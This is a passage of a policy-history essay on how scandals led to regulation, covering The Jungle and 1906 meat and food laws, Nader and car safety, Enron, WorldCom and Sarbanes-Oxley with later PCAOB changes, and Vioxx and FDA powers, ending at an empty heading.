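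## Having a remedy ready when attention peaks, as with The Jungle and Unsafe at Any Speed

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) were as well timed as Carl Levin's hearing on Goldman Sachs. Officials and lawmakers were already working on the problems each book described when it came out. Both books mattered, but people usually overstate their role by crediting *The Jungle* with creating modern meat inspection and the first general food and drug law, and *Unsafe at Any Speed* with creating federal car safety standards.

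### Twenty-seven years of food bills

Congress received its first broad bill against adulterated food in 1879. That year a trade-paper editor persuaded his brother-in-law, a wholesale grocer, to offer a prize for the best draft law, as Young recounts in *The Long Struggle for the Law*. An English food analyst won by adapting a British act of 1875, and a Connecticut congressman introduced a revised version of the winning draft in 1881. Honest traders wanted a law because they were being undercut by cheap fakes, such as "strawberry jam" made of apple scraps, glucose, coal-tar dye and timothy seeds.

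EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* counts about 160 food and drug bills by 1906, of which Congress had passed eight limited ones, mostly on imports and exports. Broad bills passed the Senate once and the House twice, but none passed both. Butter producers wanted wording that would hurt margarine, and straight whiskey distillers wanted wording that would hurt blenders. Patent medicine makers joined the opposition when the bill began to cover their products. Opponents seldom argued against pure food in public and instead used parliamentary procedure to prevent a vote.

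Harvey Wiley, the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist, did the most to keep the bill alive. Between 1898 and 1900 he bargained over the text with brewers, beekeepers, druggists and state officials at three national congresses. In 1902 he began feeding borax and other preservatives to a dozen young volunteers to see whether the chemicals harmed them. Newspapers called the volunteers the Poison Squad and also told readers about the pending bill in their stories.

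President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress for a food law in December 1905, and the Senate passed one by 63 votes to 4 in February 1906. *The Jungle* came out as a book that same month, so it can't have had much to do with the Senate vote. It mattered more in the House, where the leadership seemed ready to let the bill die again. During the uproar over meat that followed the book, Roosevelt called in the Speaker and insisted on a vote, and the House passed the bill by 241 to 17. The FDA's history credits Wiley's persistence as much as the novel.

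### What Sinclair wrote and what readers noticed

Sinclair, a socialist, wrote *The Jungle* to expose the misery of Chicago's meatpacking workers. Only a few pages described filthy meat, but readers remembered those pages, and meat sales fell by half. Sinclair said he had aimed at the public's heart and "by accident I hit it in the stomach" (quoted in Mother Jones' *The Jungle at 100*, 2006).

Other writers had already made similar charges. *The Triumph of Conservatism*, by the historian Gabriel Kolko, describes a January 1904 series on the packing houses in the British medical journal *The Lancet* and an American magazine's attack on diseased meat in April 1905. Neither aroused the public. Sinclair had a better story and a publisher who sent free copies to newspapers, and by 1906 the large packers were also unpopular for allegedly fixing prices.

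However, a novel is poor evidence for a law. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) reports that Sinclair admitted in an interview that he had visited the plants only three times, once on a guided tour. Investigators from the Department of Agriculture accused him of "willful and deliberate misrepresentations of fact" and found no sign of the poisoned rats he claimed packers processed into food. But the department was also defending its own meat inspectors, and Roosevelt wanted a second opinion.

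### An official report, used as a threat

Roosevelt sent Charles Neill, the commissioner of labor, and James Bronson Reynolds, a former settlement-house worker, to Chicago for two and a half weeks. In *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, Reynolds and Neill (1906) stated as fact only what they had seen, and rejected most of the affidavits offered to them. They watched workers shovel meat from floors that other workers spat on. They saw a freshly cleaned hog carcass slide part way into a men's privy, and two employees hang it up with the others without washing it. A pile of scraps intended for "potted ham" contained pigskin and bits of rope.

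Their most useful finding for lawmakers was that packers' labels implied more inspection than the meat had received. Congress had set up federal meat inspection in 1890 and 1891, mainly to reassure European governments that had banned American pork. Inspectors examined animals at slaughter but did not follow the meat through the rest of the plant, yet the packers labelled their cans as inspected under the act of Congress and added "Quality guaranteed". At two plants, workers were removing labels from old cans, some more than two years old, to put on new ones. Lawmakers could see from this gap in the inspection system what to change, which they could not learn from shocking scenes in a novel.

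Meanwhile, Senator Albert Beveridge drafted a meat inspection bill in May, consulting Reynolds and the secretary of agriculture. He attached it to the annual bill funding the Department of Agriculture, which Congress had to pass, and the Senate approved it on 25 May without opposition. Roosevelt held back the report and threatened to publish it if the House weakened the bill. James Wadsworth, who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, sided with the packers anyway, so Roosevelt sent the report to Congress on 4 June.

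In his covering message, he also threatened to stop packers from putting inspection labels on canned products unless Congress extended inspection to every stage of processing. He could do that without a new law, and it would have hurt companies that relied on the label to sell meat abroad. The Houston Post (1906) reported that eight packers issued a joint denial that night, insisting that their plants were clean.

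At the House hearings that followed, Neill's testimony suggested that he and Reynolds, neither of whom knew the industry, had sometimes mistaken the ordinary unpleasantness of slaughter for poor hygiene. That was a fair criticism of parts of their report, but it didn't apply to the rope in the ham or the new labels on old cans.

### Who would pay for the inspectors

By June few members of Congress openly opposed inspection. Members argued instead over its cost and whether cans should carry a date. Beveridge's bill charged packers a fee for each animal, which Roosevelt said would never exceed 8 cents. Roosevelt would have preferred the government to pay, but he feared that Congress would cut the inspectors' budget once the public lost interest. He thought such a cut would be "not only easy but natural".

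The packers wanted taxpayers to pay for inspection, as they had since 1891, and they did not want dates on labels that might put customers off edible meat. Wadsworth asked a National Live Stock Association lawyer to draft a version the packers could accept. The House held firm on both points, and the Senate eventually yielded. The final law provided $3 million for inspection, compared with a previous high of $800,000. It also made the appropriation permanent, so Congress did not have to vote for the money each year, which partly met Roosevelt's objection.

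Roosevelt signed both laws on 30 June 1906. The Meat Inspection Act required federal inspection of all meat sold across state lines, including processed products, and sanitary standards in the plants. The Food and Drugs Act banned adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs from interstate trade and gave Wiley's bureau the job of finding violations. Meat sold within a single state stayed outside the inspection law. Kolko notes that federal laws still covered only 68% of the country's meat in 1944.

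The Food and Drugs Act also left out the detailed food standards that agricultural chemists had wanted, so officials had to argue afterwards about which ingredients were harmful. Wiley soon suggested that saccharin, which Roosevelt took in his coffee, was dangerous. In January 1908 Roosevelt set up a board of scientists to settle such disputes and chose the discoverer of saccharin to lead it.

The workers gained cleaner plants but little else. Reynolds and Neill had reported that teenage girls stood at work for ten hours a day and that some women worked in unventilated rooms at 38°F (3°C). But their legislative proposals covered animals, meat products and buildings, and did not mention hours or wages. The public's disgust was probably the main reason. Another was that Congress could build on an existing statute and government bureau for meat inspection, while Beveridge had no comparable bill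 to raise the workers' pay.

### Did the large packers want the law?

Kolko argued that the large packers welcomed regulation, the reverse of what historians had claimed. They had two plausible motives. A government stamp would help them sell meat in Europe, and compulsory inspection would impose costs on their smaller competitors. The six largest packers slaughtered less than half of the country's cattle, and the number of companies in the industry grew by 52% between 1899 and 1909.

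The packers' statements support him. J. Ogden Armour, who ran one of the largest companies, wrote in March 1906 that the big packers strongly favoured inspection. Thomas Wilson, who represented the Chicago companies at the House hearings, asked Congress to extend it. After the law passed, the secretary of agriculture promised packers "the most rigid and severe inspection on the face of the earth", and the minutes record loud applause. Sinclair himself pointed out that federal inspection had begun at the packers' request.

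Newman, an economist at the free-market Mises Institute, agrees with Kolko that the law favoured large companies, but finds that they never campaigned for it. Beveridge's bill threatened them while their sales were falling, and they lobbied to change it into a form they could accept.

The order of events fits Newman's account better. In May the Senate passed Beveridge's original version without opposition, even though it contained the fee and the dates that the packers disliked, so senators were evidently willing to vote against the packers. That weakens Kolko's argument that the nearly unanimous votes in Congress were hard to explain if the packers had opposed the bill. The packers had also wanted exports and weaker competitors for years before 1906, so those motives can't explain why Congress acted that summer. They do help explain the law's terms, since taxpayers paid for the inspectors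 and the cans carried no dates.

### Road safety before Nader's book

By the mid-1960s the federal government had safety standards for every major form of transport except cars, as Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* noted. States regulated cars instead, and more than half had no vehicle inspection law. Road accidents killed 49,000 Americans in 1965. Carmakers blamed drivers and bad roads. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice-president, explained why his industry did not make its cars safer: "Styling sells cars and safety does not."

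Nader argued that manufacturers designed cars for style and power at the expense of the people inside them. His best-known chapter was about the Chevrolet Corvair, which had a rear engine and, in its early versions, a swing-axle rear suspension. In a hard turn, the outer rear wheel of a swing-axle car can tuck under the body. Curbside Classic's *1960-1963 Chevrolet Corvair* explains that the back of the car then rises and swings outward. The driver can easily lose control when this happens.

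Senator Ribicoff's subcommittee, which Nader advised, began its hearings eight months before *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared. According to the Levin Center, the subcommittee held 11 hearings over a year, questioned 46 witnesses and produced 1,600 pages of testimony.

The text of the law came from the president's staff. On 2 March 1966 Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a traffic safety act, and the chairmen of the Senate and House commerce committees introduced his bill that day. The bill allowed but did not require the secretary of commerce to set safety standards, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. Ribicoff objected that the industry could build 50 million more cars without any regulation.

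After the scandal over General Motors' detectives, the Senate committee made standards compulsory and set a deadline of 31 January 1967 for the first ones. The Senate passed the bill by 76 to 0 in June, and the House passed its version unanimously in August. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September, six months after the first draft reached Congress. That left less than five months before the first deadline, but the Act required officials to base the initial standards on existing ones, some of which the government had written for the cars it bought.

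The Act let inspectors enter factories and obtain safety records, so officials could check a company's claims against its files. It also required manufacturers to tell the government and car owners about defects. Lecker (2021) lists William Haddon, a physician, as the first head of the new National Traffic Safety Agency. Congress moved the agency's work into the new Department of Transportation that October, and the agency later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

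### The government clears the Corvair

In September 1970 Nader asked the transport secretary to look into General Motors' test records on the Corvair. NHTSA's resulting *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) concluded, contrary to Nader's claims, that the car was no more likely than comparable models to go out of control or roll over.

NHTSA's engineers reviewed General Motors' records and tested a 1963 Corvair against a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen, a Renault and a 1967 Corvair. Most cars of the time understeered, drifting towards the outside of a turn as they cornered harder. The early Corvair did the same until its sideways acceleration reached about 0.4g, or 40% of the force of gravity. Between 0.4g and 0.5g it began to oversteer, turning more tightly than the driver intended. But General Motors found in its research that drivers surprised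 by an obstacle rarely cornered harder than about 0.3g. In the comparative tests, the Volkswagen and the Renault sometimes tipped far enough to count as rolling over, but the Corvair never did.

The report acknowledged several limits to these tests. Nobody had validated them or matched them to real driving. The engineers used dry roads with good grip and tried incorrect tyre pressures in only one manoeuvre. They refused a request for independent observers, although three outside engineers later reviewed the work. One accident study found that Corvairs rolled over more often than other cars, and another found that they rolled over slightly less often. Lamm, in *The Flaws that Undid the Corvair*, says that many experts still thought the car was too prone to spin.

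The finding is a good reason not to repeat the Corvair chapter as established fact, but it does less to weaken the case for the 1966 law. NHTSA asked whether the Corvair was worse than its rivals, while Nader's broader complaint was that the whole industry neglected safety. The early standards also had little to do with cornering. They covered better brakes and features that protect people in any car that crashes, including seat belts, collapsible steering columns, padded dashboards and stronger door latches. There was still no federal standard for handling in 1972.

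### Did safer cars make people drive worse?

The economist Sam Peltzman made a more serious objection in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which was that drivers may take more risks when seat belts and softer dashboards make crashes less dangerous. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the required equipment. Peltzman used trends from before regulation to estimate how many people would have died without it, and found almost no overall benefit. Some of his results suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians died.

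Later research has mostly found that safety equipment saves lives even if some drivers take more risks because of it. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they adopted seat-belt laws. They found that greater belt use reduced total deaths, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive less carefully. But belt use saved fewer lives than NHTSA had assumed, so Peltzman was right to distrust estimates based only on engineering.

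Supporters of the law have exaggerated too. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group that Nader helped found, claims that the changes cut deaths by 80% and saved more than 3.5 million lives by 2014, and the Levin Center repeats this claim. The 80% matches the fall in deaths per mile driven, but that rate had been declining for decades before 1966, and the fall also reflects better roads, better emergency care and less drunk driving. NHTSA estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved a little over 600,000 lives since 1960. That is still a very large benefit, although it includes lives saved by some equipment that manufacturers introduced before the government required it.

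### What has to be ready

A prepared bill doesn't have to be finished. Wiley's allies had spent decades revising theirs, whereas Beveridge wrote his in a few weeks by extending the 1891 system. Johnson's bill was too weak, but it gave senators something to amend while the public was paying attention. If they had started from nothing in March 1966, they might still have been arguing over definitions when newspapers stopped covering the issue.

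A drafted bill also needs a sponsor who can get it to a vote. Wiley had a bill and a broad coalition for years, but House leaders could ignore both until Roosevelt intervened. The car safety bill had the president's support from the start, and its sponsors chaired the committees that would handle it. Bills on many subjects are waiting in Congress, so a draft without such a sponsor is a poor predictor of whether an exposure will lead to a law.

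Official confirmation matters most when the company can attack the original source. Sinclair had written fiction, so Roosevelt needed investigators who could report what they had seen. Road deaths required less confirmation because nobody disputed the number. People did dispute whether car design was partly to blame, and Ribicoff had been collecting evidence on that in hearings for almost a year.

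Funding is the easiest part of a remedy to overlook, because a law can pass without enough of it. Before 1906 the Department of Agriculture could not afford to send inspectors to every plant that wanted them. Reynolds and Neill found too few inspectors at large plants and none at some small companies, which could legally sell uninspected meat anywhere in the United States.

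## Writing duties that check what companies report, as with Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Unlike some meatpackers in 1906, which had no inspector, Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company, had outside auditors who checked their accounts every year. Federal law had required these audits of listed companies since the 1930s. In 2001 and 2002 both companies admitted that they had reported profits they never made. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 to try to make audits reliable.

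### Auditors who depended on their clients

An auditor examines a company's books and gives an opinion on whether its accounts follow accepted rules. Investors rely on that opinion, but the company pays for it. By the 1990s the large accounting firms were also selling consulting to the companies they audited. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. A partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk.

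The profession largely policed itself, with the big firms reviewing one another. Andersen announced in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, that it had passed a review by its competitor Deloitte & Touche.

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC in the 1990s, tried to stop auditors from selling consulting services to their audit clients. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, recounts that Levitt lacked the political support for a full ban. In November 2000 he settled for a narrower ban and a rule that companies disclose what they pay their auditors. Harvey Pitt, who had represented the accounting firms in that fight, became the SEC's chairman the following year.

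### Warnings about Enron

Reporters raised doubts about Enron before anyone leaked its papers. In March 2001 Bethany McLean of Fortune asked how the company made its money and found that even analysts who recommended the shares struggled to explain it. That October The Wall Street Journal reported on partnerships run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, which had helped the company keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Enron corrected several years of reported profits in November and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

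Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in August 2001, first in an anonymous letter and then in person. She wrote that she feared Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay asked the law firm Vinson & Elkins to look into her concerns, although it had worked on some of the deals she questioned. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation. *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (Moberly, 2012) reports that Fastow tried to fire Watkins, and that a Vinson & Elkins lawyer advised Enron that neither Texas nor federal law protected her.

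The public first saw Watkins's letter in January 2002, when congressional investigators released it six weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, although she is often credited with exposing the company. The letter showed what Lay had known, and the lawyer's advice gave senators a strong argument for an anti-retaliation law.

### The WorldCom entry

WorldCom's fraud was simpler. The company paid other telephone companies to carry its customers' calls and called these payments line costs. They were running costs, so accounting rules required WorldCom to deduct them from its profit immediately. Instead, it recorded some as capital spending, as if it had bought equipment.

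A company deducts the cost of equipment from its profit over the years it uses the equipment. If it spends $100 on line costs, its profit for that year should fall by $100. If it pretends the money bought a machine with a ten-year life, its profit falls by only $10 and the other $90 appears in its accounts as an asset, even though it has spent the same amount of cash.

According to the SEC's complaint of June 2002, WorldCom moved $3.055 billion of line costs in 2001 and $797 million in the first quarter of 2002. Adding those costs back turns both periods' profits into losses:

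| | 2001 | First quarter of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported profit before tax | $2,393 million | $240 million |
| Line costs recorded as assets | $3,055 million | $797 million |
| Result with those costs deducted | −$662 million | −$557 million |

The table leaves out any depreciation WorldCom had already charged on the false assets. Including it would make the losses slightly smaller. News reports, such as ABC News' *WorldCom Admits $3.8 Billion Accounting Trick* (2002), gave the 2001 profit after tax, which was $1.4 billion.

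WorldCom's executives wanted to match Wall Street analysts' forecasts, and in late 2000 they did so by drawing down reserves, which are amounts a company sets aside in its accounts for expected bills. This raised profits by more than $1.2 billion in two quarters. In its complaint against David Myers, the company's controller, the SEC alleges that executives turned to line costs once they thought that drawing further on the reserves would risk discovery.

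Cynthia Cooper, who ran WorldCom's internal audit department, uncovered the transfers in the spring of 2002, when her team reviewed capital spending and found huge entries that nobody could support with documents. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the review. She took the matter to the board's audit committee instead, and the board fired Sullivan and disclosed the problem on 25 June. Unlike Watkins, who had relied on Lay to investigate, Cooper could examine the ledgers herself and bypass the executives to report to directors.

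Andersen, which had also audited WorldCom, said that Sullivan had withheld information about line costs, according to CRN's *WorldCom Plunges Step Closer To Bankruptcy After Latest Accounting Scandal*. That is a weak excuse, since an audit is supposed to catch executives who withhold information. WorldCom's *Report of Investigation*, which directors commissioned after the scandal, blamed Andersen's inadequate audits, poor financial controls and staff who lacked the courage to speak up.

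Once Cooper had found the entries, she could show they were wrong, because accounting rules define what counts as an asset. Frontier AI developers have few agreed rules of this kind for reporting safety tests, so an outside auditor with full access to a developer's files might still find it hard to prove that the company had misreported a result.

### Five weeks in the summer of 2002

Enron's collapse alone led only to a mild bill, which the Republican-controlled House passed in April 2002 by 334 votes to 90. The bill created an overseer for auditors but left the SEC, now under Pitt, to decide how that body would work. An amendment requiring executives to certify their companies' accounts had failed in committee by one vote. The full House voted 318 to 39 against a proposal for a government agency to audit listed companies.

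Democrats controlled the Senate by one vote, and Paul Sarbanes, who chaired its Banking Committee, wanted a stronger law. Phil Gramm, the committee's senior Republican, introduced 77 of the 123 amendments to Sarbanes's bill. Sarbanes eventually won over Michael Enzi, a Republican and the Senate's only certified public accountant, by allowing up to two accountants on the overseer's board. The committee approved the bill 17 to 4 in June, but the Senate's leaders did not expect the full Senate to vote until after the August recess.

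WorldCom made its announcement a week after the committee's vote. The Senate began debating the bill on 8 July and passed it by 97 votes to 0 on 15 July. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy six days later. On 25 July the House approved the final text by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July, 35 days after WorldCom's disclosure.

Romano gives several reasons for the rush. Share prices had fallen by more than a third in a year, shrinking voters' savings just before the November elections. Between January and July, 471 of the 613 business stories on the main television networks' evening news were about corporate scandals, compared with 52 of 489 in the same months of 2001. Business groups were also divided. The Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, supported the Senate bill, while the Chamber of Commerce, whose members are mostly small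 firms, opposed it.

Republican senators also miscalculated when they helped speed the bill through the Senate, expecting to weaken it in negotiations with the House. WorldCom went bankrupt as those negotiations were starting. A second huge fraud, with the same auditor, made it much harder to dismiss Enron as an exception, and Republicans accepted nearly all of the Senate's text.

### What the Act requires

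Companies still write their own accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley, and private firms still audit them. The Act added checks where the old system had failed.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act ended the auditing profession's self-policing by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the SEC supervises. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for it, so its budget does not depend on an annual vote in Congress. Roosevelt had worried about meat inspectors depending on such a vote. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, read the auditors' working papers and interview staff. The board can fine a firm or revoke the registration it needs to audit listed companies.

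The public learns only part of what the inspectors find. Their reports do not name the companies whose audits they criticise, and criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. But firms evidently fear the inspections. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because senior staff had used leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

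To reduce auditors' dependence on their clients, the Act bans them from selling those clients most kinds of consulting, such as designing accounting software. The lead partner on an audit must step aside after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the executives, now hires the auditor, though the company still pays the bill.

Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had told Congress that he was not an accountant and had not known of any wrongdoing. The Act makes that defence harder to use. Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify each annual and quarterly report and confirm that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew.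 In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under this provision, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

WorldCom's internal controls had failed, and staff could move hundreds of millions of dollars between accounts without supporting documents. A 1977 law already required adequate controls, but companies did not have to publish an assessment of them. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires management to test the controls every year and report the results, and the outside auditor to give its own opinion. A tester might take a sample of large entries and check that each has an invoice and a second person's approval. This can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it.

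Congress wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's anti-retaliation protection with the Enron whistleblower Sherron Watkins in mind. It covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, and lets them seek reinstatement and back pay. Audit committees must also give staff a way to complain anonymously about accounting.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's new criminal penalties included up to 20 years in prison for destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that had not yet begun. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron papers as the SEC's inquiry approached. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002 under an older law against persuading others to destroy evidence. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had collapsed.

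### Did Congress choose the right remedies?

A remedy that is ready when a scandal breaks may still be a bad one. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that Democrats used Enron to revive Levitt's old proposals without asking whether they would have prevented the fraud. The Senate debated the bill for only a week and added a ban on company loans to executives without discussion, although the Banking Committee had decided that disclosure was enough.

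Romano also argues that research available at the time gave little support to the new rules on how companies run themselves. Of 16 studies of audit committees, ten found no benefit from making every member independent, and another had inconsistent results. She found that 19 studies, a large majority of those on auditors' consulting work, gave no evidence that it made audits worse. Only two studies had tested executive certification, and their results conflicted. Romano would have made these rules optional and required Congress to review any law it passes in an emergency.

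Enron's audit committee already consisted of outside directors, and an accounting professor chaired it, which supports part of Romano's argument. The studies of auditors' consulting work are less decisive, because they mostly look for small differences in accounting quality across many ordinary companies and could miss a rare case in which a very large client corrupts its auditor. Romano's critique also leaves out the PCAOB, which she treats as a separate kind of reform, so it gives little reason to doubt the value of inspecting auditors.

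Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the drafting was uneven but argues that the Act appeared to have improved how companies were run. The economist Oliver Hart is closer to Romano, and in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2009) he attributes the law to the public's need for action in a crisis, not to sound principles.

The SEC underestimated what section 404 would cost. In 2003 it predicted an average of about $91,000 a year per company, excluding the auditor's fee. A 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies put the average first-year cost, including that fee, at about $4.4 million. In 2007 the PCAOB told auditors to concentrate on the riskiest areas, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's test of controls.

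In a well-known 2007 defence of the Act, Harvard law professor John Coates argued that its costs came early and were already falling, while its benefits, such as less fraud and more reliable accounts, would build up over time. In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed 120 research papers. They found that the direct costs had been substantial and had burdened small companies most, but had declined. In surveys, people familiar with the Act said it had improved financial reporting.

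That is moderately good evidence for the Act, but opinions about better reporting do not show how many frauds it prevented. The law covered every large American listed company at about the same time, and their managers had all just seen Enron and WorldCom collapse, so researchers have no clean comparison group. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that the Act's costs and benefits still could not be fully calculated. Coates (2025) was still discussing the subject with a House subcommittee more than two decades after the Act passed.

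### Few whistleblowers won

The anti-retaliation protection looked strong as written. An employee had to show only that reporting fraud contributed to the punishment. The employer then had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. Supporters called it the best such law in the world.

Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* examined every decision from the first three years. Employees filed 491 complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress had assigned to investigate them. OSHA decided 361 cases and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. Judges at the Labor Department, OSHA's parent, heard 93 appeals and found for the employee in six. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported that the department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066 by June 2010.

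Some of the complaints were surely weak, and defence lawyers said most were, but many failed before anyone considered whether the company had retaliated. Employees had only 90 days to complain, and a third of those who lost before the judges had missed that deadline. Judges also refused to protect people who worked for a listed company's private subsidiaries or contractors. When OSHA considered whether an employee had been punished for whistleblowing, it sided with the employee in 10.7% of cases, while the judges did so in 55.6%. The comparison is rough because the judges reached that question in very few cases, but Moberly concludes that OSHA was applying a tougher standard of proof than Congress had written.

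Later improvements to the whistleblower protection came too late for an employee fired in 2003. In 2010, Congress doubled the deadline for filing a retaliation complaint to 180 days, extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries, and authorized payments for some tips to the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the protection covers contractors' employees, and in 2024 that a whistleblower need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

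### The audit overseer in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB is less independent than Congress intended. Under the Act, the SEC could remove board members only for good cause, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection. The SEC has since removed board members under chairmen appointed by presidents of each party.

In May 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Lawmakers dropped the proposal after the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not qualify for the special budget procedure they were using. In July the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). By the end of January 2026 the SEC had replaced four of the five members.

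The PCAOB (2026) states that its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects, before retiring in 2019. The Act allows an accountant to become chair after five years out of practice. Experience of large audits is useful in the job, but it can also make a regulator sympathetic to the firms. The SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9% to $362 million, including cuts of $6 million to inspections and $4 million to enforcement, according to *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*, a summary by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer.

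Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to decide which clients and accounts to scrutinize. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he thinks this could let the board inspect more audits. It could also steer inspectors away from problems that a firm has missed or wants to hide, unless they still choose some audits themselves.

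The board also planned to close its office for investors' concerns, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). But it still enforces the law. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes the largest mass revocation in the board's history, and a new standard for audit firms' quality controls takes effect on 15 December 2026.

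## Strengthening a regulator that already exists, as with Vioxx and the 2007 drug safety law

Congress had to create a new body in 2002 to inspect auditors, but medicines already had a regulator, the FDA. The agency could block the sale of a new drug until the company had shown it was safe and effective, but had much weaker powers over drugs already on sale. That weakness became a national issue after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA several new powers.

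### What the FDA could not order

A company that wants approval for a drug will usually run whatever trial the FDA asks for. Before 2007, the agency lost most of that leverage once it approved the drug. It could propose to withdraw its approval, but the company could demand a hearing, and the process could take years. For anything milder, such as a stronger warning on the label or another safety study, the FDA generally had to persuade the company.

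Yet some dangers become clear only after approval. Merck had tested Vioxx on about 5,000 people, but only about 750 of them had taken the usual doses for a year or more. Once a drug was on sale, the FDA relied heavily on doctors to report suspected side effects. Doctors may well report sudden liver failure in a young patient, but they have much less reason to suspect a painkiller when a 65-year-old has a heart attack.

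### The two Vioxx trials

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding, and Merck hoped Vioxx would be gentler on the stomach. According to the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), Merck's scientists had suggested in 1996 that patients taking Vioxx might have more heart disease than those taking an aspirin-like drug. Before approval, an FDA reviewer also wrote that only a larger database could settle the question.

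Merck's VIGOR trial randomly assigned about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or a high dose of Vioxx. The Vioxx patients had fewer stomach problems but about five times as many heart attacks. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the committee that treating 1,000 such patients with Vioxx for a year would probably prevent 24 stomach or gut problems, about eight of them serious, and cause six more heart attacks.

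Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. This was hard to rule out because the trial had no placebo group, since patients without pain relief would have suffered and dropped out. But for Vioxx to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. Aspirin prevents only about 20–35%, according to Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford rheumatology researcher who also testified. In a 2001 warning letter, the FDA called Merck's claims about Vioxx's heart safety "simply incomprehensible".

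The New England Journal of Medicine published the trial in November 2000. The paper reported four heart attacks among the naproxen patients and 17 among the Vioxx patients, who had actually had 20. The journal's editors issued an "expression of concern" in December 2005, after lawyers suing Merck obtained a memo showing that at least two of the authors had known about the other three well before publication. The authors replied that those heart attacks came after the trial's cut-off date for heart problems. The editors considered it indefensible that this date was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems. The three cases also undermined the paper's suggestion that only patients already at high risk had been harmed.

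The FDA knew about all 20 heart attacks, so the omission misled doctors more than it misled the regulator. Even so, the agency was slow to act. Merck gave it the VIGOR results in June 2000 and outside advisers discussed them in February 2001, but the label didn't change until April 2002. The new text appeared under "Precautions" rather than the more prominent "Warnings". Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, conceded at the hearing that the change had taken much longer than usual, but noted that Merck was still collecting data. She told another Senate committee in 2005 that the FDA had to negotiate a label's wording with the company.

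A second Merck trial, APPROVe, tested whether the ordinary dose of Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Patients taking Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those taking a placebo, so Merck could not attribute the difference to naproxen, as it had before. It withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, when about two million people were taking it. Merck said the extra risk began only after 18 months of use. The journal that published APPROVe removed that claim from the paper in 2006, after Merck disclosed that it had misdescribed a statistical test.

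### David Graham's estimate

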